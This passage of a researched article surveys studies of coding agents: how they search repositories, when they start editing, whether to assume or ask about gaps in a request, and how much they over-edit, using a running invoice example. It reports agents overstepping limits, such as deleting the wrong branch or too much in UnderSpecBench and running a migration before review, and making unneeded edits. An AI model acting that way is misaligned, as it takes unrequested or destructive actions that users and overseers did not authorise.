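Low line coverage is probably less bad than it sounds, because a reference region averaged more than 300 lines, and an agent that picked out the one crucial function in each would still score poorly. The agents' selections also supported repairs for 41.3 to 50.3% of issues, not far below the 59.7% for the reference regions. The comparison includes too few search methods to show how well line coverage predicts repairs. Line coverage's linear correlation with the repair rate is 0.62, compared with 0.93 for finding the right files, but it has the higher rank correlation, at 0.80 against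 0.70.

Incomplete reading explains a much larger share of failures on some projects than on others. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether GPT-5, in its failed runs in the SWE-agent harness, had viewed at least half of the files and functions that the reference patch changed. It fell short of that in 11% of failures on SWE-bench Verified, which uses well-known Python projects, and in 60% on PolyBench Verified, which also covers Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

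Familiarity with the repositories could account for some of that gap. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) disguises the repositories in SWE-bench Verified without changing what their code does. The share of tasks that models solved then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Models also took more actions, and more than 80% of the additional actions were for exploring and locating code. A company's private invoicing code is unlikely to be in a model's training data, so an agent will probably search it less well than results on famous projects suggest.

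Kim and colleagues also report that the five more capable models, when run in SWE-agent, edited at least half of the right functions but still wrote an incorrect patch in 64 to 69% of their failures on SWE-bench Verified. This is hard to reconcile with the 13.8 to 16.1% in the table above. Majgaonkar and colleagues required a patch to match every function, but the two standards are identical when the reference patch changes only one function, so stricter scoring is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The studies also used different models and may have identified functions differently. For now, the file-level results are safer to rely on.

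Reading in larger pieces may help an agent choose between functions. *RepoNav* (2026) notes that many search tools return a flat list of snippets, although an agent that has found the right file still has to compare several candidate functions. *Inquest* (2026) describes a system that traces faults from logs and reads each candidate file whole, or in whole functions, before naming the faulty ones. It named the correct module in 90.2% of cases. Its first choice of function was correct in 53.8% of cases, compared with 39.8% for a less structured agent. The system also works in fixed stages, which the other agent lacks, so the way it reads may not explain the whole difference.

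### When agents start editing

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by 19 agents, which combined 8 harnesses with 14 language models. Agents that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer (−0.78).

Two runs on the task django-15863 illustrate the difference. A Django function that formats numbers for display was losing precision on decimal values, and the fix needed only one line. Both agents used the SWE-agent harness, one with Claude 4 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4. The Claude agent browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times. The GPT-4 agent found the right file but edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.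 The Claude run succeeded in 37 actions, and the GPT-4 run failed after 36.

Length is a poor sign of failure in larger samples too. Majgaonkar and colleagues did find that failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5% longer on average than successful ones, and failed runs were also longer for all 19 agents in the later study. But agents both take more steps and fail more often on harder tasks. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. This comparison has its own bias, because a stronger agent may habitually take more steps.

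Models began editing at very different points. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task and solved 15.1% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at step 9.4 on average, and the two agents that used it solved 78.3% and 79.2%. Claude 4 Sonnet, in the OpenHands harness, started at about step 9.5 and solved 70.4%. Each agent's timing was largely the same for small and large patches, so harder tasks don't explain the later edits.

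The models that started editing late were mostly newer and stronger, so they may succeed for other reasons. A delay helps only if the agent learns something useful in the meantime, so an agent won't necessarily improve just by waiting ten steps. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Editing before understanding

In *RepoProbe*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) define edit bias as the tendency to propose code changes before understanding how the existing code fits together. They collected 500 questions that developers had asked about 50 projects and had 20 models answer them using Claude Code. For three of the models, another model classified the type of failure in answers that scored below 60%. Edit bias accounted for 10.4% of these answers from GPT-5.2, 13.0% from Claude and 24.0% from Gemini 3 Pro. On average, misinterpreting code that the model had found was about twice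 as common as edit bias, at 32.7% against 15.8%.

In one case, GPT-5.2 followed the wording of a user's request but missed its purpose. The user asked whether a project could add a setting for where it saved its logs. The user's underlying problem was that Windows had refused to create a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) without a special privilege. GPT-5.2 explained how to add the setting, but the program would still have tried to create the link and crashed. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead.

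These percentages describe weak answers to questions, so they don't show how often an agent starts editing too early when its task is to change code. Yang and colleagues checked by hand the answers that a model had labelled as edit bias, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the model missed. There is some sign of the same problem in real sessions, where Tang and colleagues often traced wrong diagnoses to premature action.

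An early misreading tends to last because it determines what the agent looks at next. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a task in which a mathematics library gave wrong answers when dividing polynomials. OpenHands and Prometheus reproduced the error but attributed it to the library's handling of symbols. Their fixes caused new errors, which the agents tried to correct with more code. OpenHands's final patch passed its own tests but was still wrong. SWE-agent identified the type of division as the likely cause from the start and solved the task.

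An agent can also find the right file and still misunderstand the design. None of the 19 agents studied by Mehtiyev and Assunção solved any of 12 tasks whose reference fixes changed at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. The researchers attribute 10 of the failures to poor architectural judgement. Often the agent fixed the symptom in one part of the program when the cause was in another.

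One of these tasks involved matplotlib, a plotting library that doubles a figure's resolution setting on high-density screens. The library also saved the doubled value, so the value doubled again each time a user saved and reopened a figure. The best agent tried to prevent the doubling and edited four files of display code. The maintainers changed three lines so that the library saved the original value. Hidden tests may explain part of why these tasks were hard, since a fix had to make an average of 2.42 failing tests pass, compared with 1.24 for similarly small tasks that every agent solved.

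### How much reading is enough

An agent that is about to change a value has probably read enough when it can say where the program sets that value, list every piece of code that uses it, and explain whether the request should change what each piece does. This rule of thumb isn't based on measurements, but it addresses the failures above. The matplotlib agent, for example, fixed the display code but overlooked the code that saved the same value.

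In the invoice example, the serializer reads `total` and must keep sending euros. The PDF template reads it and should show the customer's currency. The CSV export reads it through `amount_due`, and the request doesn't specify which currency the export should show. Outside programs read it through the API, and their code isn't in the repository. With this list, the agent can see that the quickest edit, converting `total` itself, would change all four.

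Knowing whether the list is complete is harder. An agent can check by searching in two different ways and comparing the results. Suppose a text search finds the serializer and the PDF template, while a test run with a deliberately broken `total` finds the serializer and the export. Each search missed something the other found, so there may be other uses that both missed.

Ecologists solve a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in an area from two rounds of trapping. They multiply the two counts and divide by the number of animals caught both times. Here that gives 2 × 2 / 1 = 4 consumers inside the repository, one more than the three found so far. With such small numbers, the estimate is only a hint. It will also be too low if both methods miss the same kind of consumer, such as an untested script that assembles the field name while running. When a second, different search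 finds nothing new, the agent can reasonably start editing.

Reading takes time and tokens and fills the context window, and an agent can keep reading until it has no steps left. In another of the runs that Majgaonkar and colleagues examined, Prometheus correctly found that the code checker pylint was applying its ignore rules too late. It then read so much about the configuration options that it hit a limit before writing a patch.

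Irrelevant code does little harm when the agent has plenty of room for it. A further experiment with *SWE-Explore*, described by The Decoder, varied how much of the reference code the repairing agent could see. On easier tasks, most repairs failed when less than half was visible, and the success rate jumped as the visible share rose from 50% to 75%. Adding irrelevant code barely affected the results. On harder tasks, seeing more of the reference code made much less difference.

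The balance changes when space is tight. *The Recall Trap* (2026) reports that with room for only 12 pieces of code, the search settings that found the most relevant code led to fewer fixed issues. The paper contrasts this with work by He, Sun and colleagues, whose system could retrieve tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. In that system, retrieving more of the relevant code raised the share of issues fixed from 70.4% to 78.6%, although only about a tenth of what it retrieved was relevant.

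The invoice agent can read all six files in full. An extra search for `amount_due` takes seconds, whereas overlooking the export could leave the company's accountants with a column that mixes euros and yen. If thousands of other functions call the function an agent needs to change, a complete list of callers would be impractical, and the agent would do better to leave the function alone and add the new behaviour beside it.

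## Filling gaps in the request: assuming or asking

Even when the agent has read every relevant file, some details of the invoice request remain unspecified. The code may not show which day's exchange rate the developer wants, so the agent has to pick one or ask her. Agents rarely ask, as the SWE-chat sessions showed. Whether they should ask more often depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and whether the user could answer.

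### What counts as an assumption

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, defines an implicit assumption precisely enough to count. A statement is an implicit assumption of a prompt and the code written for it if it meets three conditions:

1. The prompt does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but lead to meaningfully different code.

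Two versions are "meaningfully different" if they behave differently on at least one input the prompt allows. Choosing a variable name is therefore not an assumption.

Suppose the agent converts each total at the exchange rate on the day of issue. The request doesn't specify a date, the code uses the issue date, and a version that used the day of viewing would also show the customer's currency. The two versions give different amounts whenever the rate differs between those days, so all three conditions hold. They also hold if the agent keeps euro totals on invoices issued before the code change, since converting those totals would fit the request at least as well.

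Converting the amounts instead of only changing the currency symbol is a less clear case of an assumption. Taken literally, the request allows either, so conversion is an assumption. But changing only the symbol would defeat the purpose of the request, so if purpose counts, there is no acceptable alternative and the third condition fails. An agent can decide by considering why anyone would want the feature, and asking would only annoy the developer.

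Assumptions are common even in tiny programs. Wu collected 180 short programming tasks and counted 676 assumptions, or 3.8 per task, in programs that averaged 10.7 lines. One task was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The seven-line solution assumed that it should return the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, stop at the first match, and return an empty list if there was no match. GPT-4o drew up the reference list of assumptions, and two developers checked those for 30 of the tasks and accepted nearly all of them. About 22% of the assumptions concern performance, such as the choice of data structure, and many of those meet the third condition only if running time counts as behaviour.

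At the same density, a 300-line patch would contain about a hundred assumptions. Patches to an existing project probably contain fewer, because the surrounding code determines many choices, but still too many for the agent to ask about them all.

### Four ways to deal with a gap

The agent can look for the answer in the repository. Wu defines assumptions by comparing the code only with the prompt, so a choice can count as one even when the project's files settle it. If the company's credit notes already use the exchange rate from the day of issue, the agent can find and follow that precedent in a few steps, without taking the developer's time. But such evidence can be out of date. For example, a `billing_currency` field in the customer records may be left over from an abandoned project and empty for half the customers.

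The agent can also make an assumption without telling the developer. This suits choices that she wouldn't care about, or that any competent programmer would make the same way, such as printing yen without decimals. If the agent reported a hundred such choices, she would probably miss a more important one about the exchange rate. But in the code, an unreported assumption looks the same as something she asked for, and she may not discover it until a customer complains.

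A third option is for the agent to make an assumption and tell the developer, so that work continues and the developer can still object. Both OpenAI and Anthropic accept this for ordinary gaps. For example, the agent might report: "Invoices use the exchange rate from the day of issue. To use the day of viewing, change `rate_date` in `billing/rates.py`."

This only works if the agent can identify its own assumptions. Wu had several models list the assumptions in a piece of code and compared their lists with a reference list. The best combination of open models found about two thirds of the reference assumptions, and about a third of the items it listed matched nothing in the reference. GPT-4o did better, but it was compared with its own earlier answers. These models are fairly old, and newer ones may well be more reliable.

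In a smaller trial on 30 tasks, Wu also asked a model which questions it would put to the user before coding. The questions scored 0.37 for how well they matched the reference assumptions, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for a list drawn up from the finished code. The model was asking about things that might matter, before it had made the choices found in the code. An agent that asks good questions at the start may therefore still need to report its assumptions at the end.

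Finally, the agent can ask the developer. This is the only option that gets her decision before other code depends on it, but it interrupts whatever else she is doing.

### When a question is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps with the choice between assuming and asking. Let p be the probability that an assumption is wrong, R the time it would take to redo the work if so, and I the time that a question costs the developer, including the time to get back to what she was doing. Assuming costs p × R on average, and asking costs I. The agent should therefore ask when

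p × R > I.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent's choice of exchange rate has a 20% chance of being wrong, that fixing it across the six files would take 60 minutes, and that answering a question would take the developer 5 minutes. Assuming would then lose 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on average, which is more than the question would take, so the agent should ask. If it first finds the credit notes and the chance of being wrong falls to 5%, the average loss falls to 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, so the agent should proceed with its choice and mention it in the report. With these times, asking is better when the chance of being wrong is above 5/60, or about 8%.

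The rule leaves out the chance that the developer can't answer. If a question gets a usable answer with probability a, asking it saves a × p × R on average. With a = 0.4, the first question above would save 4.8 minutes but take 5, so it would no longer be worth asking.

An agent can also combine several questions into one interruption. Suppose there are three gaps, and assuming would waste 3 minutes on average for each. Asking about them separately isn't worthwhile if each interruption takes 5 minutes. But if the agent asks all three questions in one message, and each additional question takes the developer another minute, the message takes 7 minutes and saves 9.

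Irreversible actions can make R very large. Suppose the developer has reviewed and approved the migration, but the agent still has to decide whether to convert the stored totals of old invoices, which would overwrite the euro amounts. The agent is 99% sure that she wants this. If it is wrong, somebody will spend a week, or 2,400 working minutes, reconstructing the euro amounts from bank records. Assuming would lose 0.01 × 2,400 = 24 minutes on average, so the agent should ask even though it is almost certain. The break-even chance of error is now about 0.2%, and probably no agent can estimate its own chance of error that precisely.

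Stating the assumption afterwards doesn't help much here either, because the original amounts are already gone. It is better to make the choice reversible. If the agent writes the converted totals to a new column and leaves the old one alone, R falls back to perhaps an hour, and the agent may no longer need to ask.

The least reliable part of the calculation is the agent's estimate of p, the probability that its assumption is wrong. An agent that hasn't noticed a gap in effect sets p to zero, and one that has misread the request may be very confident in its reading. R, the work needed to correct a wrong assumption, grows during the run as more files come to depend on that assumption, so a question is usually more useful at the beginning.

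### Which details matter and which questions users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how much worse agents perform when bug reports omit information. They had GPT-5 sort the information in each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues into six categories, then rewrite each issue three times, leaving out different categories each time. An agent using the OpenHands harness and an open model, Seed OSS 36B, attempted 700 of these rewrites without being able to ask questions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when given the full issues.

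The researchers trained a model to predict success from the information present, then calculated Shapley values to find out which categories mattered most. A Shapley value measures how much adding one category changes the prediction, averaged over every possible order of adding the categories. Error information, such as an error message or a record of where the program crashed, had the largest average effect, at 0.183. Implementation details came next at 0.098. Expected behaviour (0.057) and external references (0.036) ranked lower. The confidence intervals overlap, so this order is tentative.

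Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the details people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most. This is doubtful because their table and text contradict each other. In the table, error information is missing from 65% of highly underspecified issues and expected behaviour from 33%, but the text swaps these figures. If the table is right, the most important information is also the most often missing.

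The ranking also comes from bug reports. A request for a new feature, such as the invoices, has no error message, and expected behaviour probably matters much more.

In a second experiment, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote questions about 500 of the shortened issues. A question counted as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see, copy or try, such as the Python version or the output of a test command. Unanswerable ones were about the program's internal workings or called for speculation, such as what would happen if the user reorganised the code. As the number of questions rose, the share that users could answer fell and the agent's success rate levelled off.

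This standard is too strict for questions about preferences. The developer could say at once whether she wants the CSV export to change, even though she has never written it down. She might not know how the export fetches its values, but the agent can find that out without asking her.

### Asking before building

For new software, the details missing from a request can determine almost everything. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, questions a simulated client, and then builds the software. The client is a language model that has the complete requirements. The agent passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test. The researchers tested two of the cheaper models under four conditions.

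| Model | No questions | Questions only before building | Questions at any time | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Scores without questions are very low partly because the tests start the program in a particular way and require a particular output format, and the agent may be able to learn such details only from the client. The results are good evidence that answers help, but they don't show whether an agent would ask on its own, because the instructions tell it to clarify these details.

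Even with those instructions, the agents did not ask enough. By the end of the questioning, the client had fully disclosed only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on which of the nine models was tested. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, passed 67% of the tasks.

An answer from the client didn't guarantee success either. When Li and colleagues quizzed the agents on requirements the client had fully disclosed, 2.8 to 6.4% of the answers were wrong, and others were incomplete. Sometimes an agent understood a requirement and still failed to implement it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should raise an error when it received malformed data. But its code first converted the data to a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so the program didn't raise the error.

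Surprisingly, both models did much worse when they could ask questions at any time than when they had to ask first. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 30 tasks only when it had to ask first, and 7 tasks only when it could ask throughout. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the numbers were 29 and 3. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that receive answers halfway through confuse their old assumptions with the new requirements. Agents that can postpone their questions may also start building too soon and never ask some of them. Stronger models might cope better. For the invoices, it is safer to settle the exchange rate before editing the data model, because the other files depend on it.

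A real client would probably be less helpful than the simulated one. A second model checked all 4,418 of the simulated client's replies for accuracy and sent back 561 for revision, and 46% of those went from wrong to right. Real clients also change their minds, which the simulated client could not do.

How an agent groups its questions also matters. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) took 750 stand-alone programming problems and made each one ambiguous in three ways: removing the goal, removing a technical condition, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user then answered the models' questions. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing conditions in an average of 1.5 turns of conversation, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% in 2.4 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to put its questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the data type, wait for the answer,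 and only then ask about the sort order.

A low average number of turns can also mean that an agent gave up early, because the average leaves out any conditions the agent never found. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, averaged about 1.6 turns but recovered only 39.6% of the conditions.

Vague words were the hardest kind of ambiguity. In a separate test without questions, GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the clear problems, 10.4% of those with a missing condition, 9.8% of those with a missing goal and 6.7% of those with a vague term. The differences between the three kinds are small, and a stand-alone problem gives the model no repository to search for an answer. The order is still plausible, because a model may notice that a condition is missing, whereas an instruction to "clean up" some data looks complete. "Show" in the invoice request is similarly vague, and an agent could easily decide whether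 it includes the CSV export without recognising that there was a choice.

### Acting on a guess

A wrong guess in a programming exercise only leads to a failed test. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies guesses in tasks where a mistake can do more damage, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work in a project), rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of such tasks. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, and only the instruction changes. It varies in how clearly it states the intended action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total.

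After each run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state and checks for two kinds of error. The agent may have acted on the wrong target (for example, deleting the wrong branch) or done more than the task required (deleting the right branch with a command so broad that it removed others too). A run can contain both errors. The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness, all of which could act without confirmation.

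| What varied in the instruction | Runs in which the agent acted, clearest or safest → vaguest or most dangerous | Of those, right target and no excess scope |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the intended action | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Clarity of the target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Potential damage | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

The last row is the most worrying because the agents hardly held back more when a mistake would do more damage, as they should under the rule p × R > I. Only the wording of the instruction conveyed the danger, and at only two levels, so a stronger warning might have had more effect. But the difference was small for all five combinations.

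The unclear targets did the most harm. At the vaguest level, an instruction might refer only to "the old one" when several objects fit that description. An agent that acts on such an instruction can't do much better than chance, so the 8.6% reflects its mistaken decision to act and is little evidence of its technical skill.

The agents chose a wrong target or exceeded the scope in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination, and in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Most of the prompts were deliberately vague, so these rates are not estimates of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

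Excess scope was most common in tasks that involved shared systems. It occurred in 77% of runs on infrastructure tasks and about 60% on deployment and traffic tasks, but in no more than 38% of runs on any other kind of task. An agent working on an invoice would make a similar mistake if it changed the whole application's default currency to show yen on the invoice.

The models differed greatly in how often they asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with a question in 38.3% of runs in one harness and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%. The harness also made a difference. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness gives the model a more obvious way to ask the user a question, though they didn't test this. None of these models is among the strongest now available.

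Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but potential damage had little effect on how often they asked. This fits the findings on answerable questions. If three branches match the description, the agent can ask which one the user means. If it is warned that the system is in production, it has a reason to be careful but no particular question to ask. It could still ask for confirmation, and probably should before an irreversible action.

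### The case against frequent questions

An agent that asked about every gap would be exhausting to work with. Users also get used to saying yes, so the more harmless questions an agent asks, the less attention they are likely to give the important ones. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In the developer survey, most respondents often approved some kinds of action without close review.

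Sometimes the user has no answer yet. The developer may never have thought about which day's rate to use, and may not know what she wants until she sees an invoice. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients revealed on average about 69% of their later requirements in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest afterward. An agent can often help more by producing two sample invoices than by asking an abstract question.

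If an agent running unattended asks about the exchange rate at one in the morning and waits for an answer, it may lose eight hours to avoid an expected 12 minutes of rework. It should pick a rate, record the choice and carry on. But it shouldn't overwrite the old totals based on an assumption. That step can wait until morning while the agent finishes the PDF template and the tests.

These objections are strong against constant questions but much weaker against a few good ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters that runs before the coding agent starts work, to ask fewer and better questions. They first trained it on 3,000 examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens the ones that score well. The score gave equal weight to four properties. Questions should not ask for information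 already in the issue, not be generic or repetitive, be answerable, and concern the categories with the highest Shapley values.

| Who asked the questions | Issues solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three of the 250 issues in the test, and its main advantage was that it asked fewer questions. In one case, GPT-5 nano asked only for information already in the issue, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, and CLARITI asked nothing.

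Still, only about 37% of the questions from either CLARITI or GPT-5 counted as answerable. When the researchers left answerability out of the training score, success fell to 24.4%, which they take as evidence that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent. That conclusion is too strong, because the result is still slightly better than asking nothing, and GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable but led to 29.6% success. CLARITI is also worse than GPT-5 at noticing gaps that only someone who understands the code would see. The exchange-rate gap is fairly easy to spot from the request, but the uncertainty about what "unchanged" means for the API field `total` is harder to spot.

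Many harnesses also let users set how much freedom the agent has, from confirming every action to full autonomy. A single setting for the whole run is crude, though, because a change to the PDF template then needs the same approval as a change to the live database. Ji and colleagues recommend full autonomy where a task affects one well-defined object, and human approval where it affects shared systems such as deployment. The agent then asks where R is large. The developer could also allow more questions while she is at her desk and fewer after she leaves. Changing the setting doesn't require the agent to estimate R, which the UnderSpecBench results suggest it does badly.

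Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, describe a tool that makes questions quicker to answer and keeps the answers in view. The programmer types in a goal, and Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about the design, five at a time, each with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. For the invoices, it might ask, "Should an invoice keep the exchange rate from the day it was issued?" The programmer can add a comment, ignore the question, or enter a decision that Aporia didn't ask about. Her decisions go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, and Aporia writes a set of tests for each one before it changes the code.

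The researchers settled on this format after trying others. In early trials, showing too many questions at once overwhelmed people, and showing too few left them waiting. Writing out every answer was also too much work.

In the main study, 14 programmers added features to a conference-management program, using Aporia for one task and Claude Code for another. Both tools used the same underlying model. Afterwards, without looking at the code, the programmers described the rules their program followed. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDF of any paper.

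Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, yet reported no significant difference in workload. Nine of them said it had raised points they hadn't considered. This partly addresses the objection that users have no answer yet, since a person who has never thought about a question may still be able to answer it once she sees the arguments on each side. Four participants found some of the questions irrelevant, and one complained that they were sometimes too detailed and sometimes too obvious.

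The study mainly measured whether programmers understood what they had built, rather than whether they got what they wanted. The two are related, since a developer who misunderstands her program is less likely to notice a wrong assumption. The participants also spent only 25 minutes on each task and were at the keyboard throughout, so the questions were much less of a burden for them than for a developer who had started a long run and turned to other work.

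## Deciding what to change and what to leave alone

Once the agent has filled the gaps in the request, it has to choose which lines to edit and which commands to run. It can omit something the task needs, over-edit by changing code the task doesn't need changed, or overreach by doing something the request doesn't authorise.

| Error | Invoice illustration | Would hidden tests notice? |
|---|---|---|
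| Omission | The agent adds currencies to the PDF and the API but forgets the CSV export | Only if a test covers the export |
| Over-editing | It rewrites the company's money library, which only had to learn that yen has no decimals | Only if the rewrite breaks something that a test covers |
| Overreach | It runs the migration before the developer has looked at it | No, because the tests examine only the patch |

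Over-editing and overreach can overlap. Rewriting the money library is over-editing, and many developers would also call it overreach. But adding a redundant check to a function the agent had to edit anyway is only over-editing, since nobody would say the agent exceeded its authority. Running the migration is overreach even if every line of the patch is necessary.

The forgotten export is an omission because the agent never considered it. If the agent had looked at the export, left it in euros and told the developer, that would have been an assumption she could have corrected in a sentence.

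### Changes that go missing

A change that spans several files is easy to leave half finished. If the agent forgets to update the CSV export, for example, the program still runs. When the agent does edit the export, it needs to know what it decided in the data model, such as which field now holds the converted amount.

*9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes an agent that updated one part of an application's state without correcting the order of the full list. In another example, a shop is supposed to take 10% off the whole order when it exceeds $40, but the agent applies the discount only to individual items above $40. A customer who buys five $10 items would get nothing off instead of $5. These examples don't show how common such omissions are.

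The best evidence on how common incomplete fixes and missed edge cases are comes from failed runs that Kim and colleagues collected in the SWE-agent harness. They made up only 7.9% of the 914 failures in which the agent had edited at least half of the right functions, although the share was 11 to 13% for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

In the largest group (39.7%), the agent reached the right code and then lost its own progress, which Kim and colleagues call coherence collapse. In most of these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final patch. In the other 97 runs (10.6% of the 914), the agent wrote something close to the maintainers' fix and later overwrote or damaged it.

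Five of those 97 runs at some point contained a patch identical to the maintainers' fix, and another 25 came very close. When the researchers submitted the five lost patches, all passed the hidden tests.

The repeated editing was much more common in long runs, so it may happen because the agent forgets what it was doing as its context window fills. But the agents overwrote nearly correct fixes about as often in short runs as in long ones, so a full context window can't be the main cause of that behavior.

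Kim and colleagues suggest saving a checkpoint whenever an edit passes the existing tests, so that a later edit can't destroy it. The five recovered patches show that some lost edits were worth saving, but the researchers found them by comparing each version with the maintainers' fix, which a working agent doesn't have. The project's existing tests are a poor substitute because they often passed before the bug was fixed, so the agent would also need a test that reproduces the bug.

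Coherence collapse offers little evidence about coordination between files, because the maintainers' fixes in this study changed an average of only 1.4 files. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger jobs. Its 20 tasks average 104 source files and more than 15,000 lines of code, and an expert would need over 1,000 minutes for each. One set of tests checks the new requirements, and another checks that existing features still work.

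The best agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, passed both sets in 16.7% of runs. Agents preserved more than 98% of the existing behaviour on average. However, in about 12 to 30% of runs, depending on the model, they broke at least one existing feature, which can make a patch bad even if everything else still works.

OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.1 broke existing features least often, but it also met the smallest share of the new requirements, at 25.3%. An agent that changes little has few chances to break anything, so a low breakage rate can mean that it left most of the work undone.

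These pass rates don't describe ordinary programming, because Feng and colleagues started with about 1,000 assignments and workflows and removed the many that Codex could already do. The models also date from February 2026 or earlier. When the researchers read 50 failed runs, they found agents repeating the same failed command, blaming the code for problems in the environment, and forgetting earlier constraints or breaking old features. They didn't count how many runs had each problem, so we don't know how many of the failures came from inconsistent edits.

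Planning the changes beforehand seems to help a lot. When people gave the agents a plan without any code, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate rose from 16.7% to 58.3%, and GPT-5.3-Codex's rose from 15.0% to 41.7%. The agents did nearly as well without a plan, at 55.0% and 40.0%, if they could see their test results and try again.

There is little evidence for Feng and colleagues' worry that the last retry makes agents change too much and break old features. Between the second and third attempts, the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 preserved all existing behaviour fell from 95% to 90%, a difference of one task out of 20. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the share rose from 95% to 100%.

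### Measuring code that the task did not need

Agents write bigger patches than human developers, but this doesn't prove that they over-edit, because some of the extra lines may be tests that the developer is glad to have. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, therefore checked whether each part of a patch was necessary. They studied 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages.

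The method has four steps:

1. Replay the agent's edits in order and record which step last wrote each line.
2. Divide the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
3. Remove one block, leave the rest of the patch in place, and run the hidden tests again.
4. Count the block as needed if a test now fails, and as unneeded if all of them still pass.

The share of needed blocks is

(number of blocks whose removal makes a test fail) / (number of blocks in the patch).

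Suppose the invoice patch has four blocks of code, which add a currency field to the data model, format the PDF, add a currency column to the CSV export, and rename a helper function. Removing either of the first two makes a test fail. Removing either of the last two doesn't, so the share of blocks that look unnecessary is 2/4, or 50%. The rename really was unnecessary, but the export column looks unnecessary only because no test covers the export.

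The method can also be misleading when two blocks do the same job. If the agent guards against a missing currency in two places, removing either guard causes no failure, so both count as unneeded, even though removing both might crash the program.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers overall, but only 0.86 times as many lines of code. The extra blocks were the unneeded ones plus all changes to test files, which the hidden tests can't judge. Of these blocks, 61% were in test files, 21% were code and 13% were documentation.

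On average, 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded. Many patches lower this average because they contain only one code block, which counts as needed because removing it removes the whole fix. Across all patches, 3,987 of about 15,190 blocks were unneeded, or 26%. The 26% figure is probably the better guide for a task like the invoices, which needs many separate edits. On DeepSWE, where most tasks add features, the average per patch was about 20%, and code made up 58% of the extra blocks.

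Whether agents over-edit more than people depends on how strict the check is. A third of the developers' own code blocks count as unneeded under the hidden tests alone, which suggests that the tests miss a good deal. Goel and colleagues therefore had GPT-6.1 Sol write small scripts that exercised the changed code, and ran them with the block, without it, and on the developers' version. They report the results for three definitions of "needed".

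| A code block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it makes a hidden test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Removing it makes a hidden test fail, or it changes behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch | 92.5% | 97.0% |
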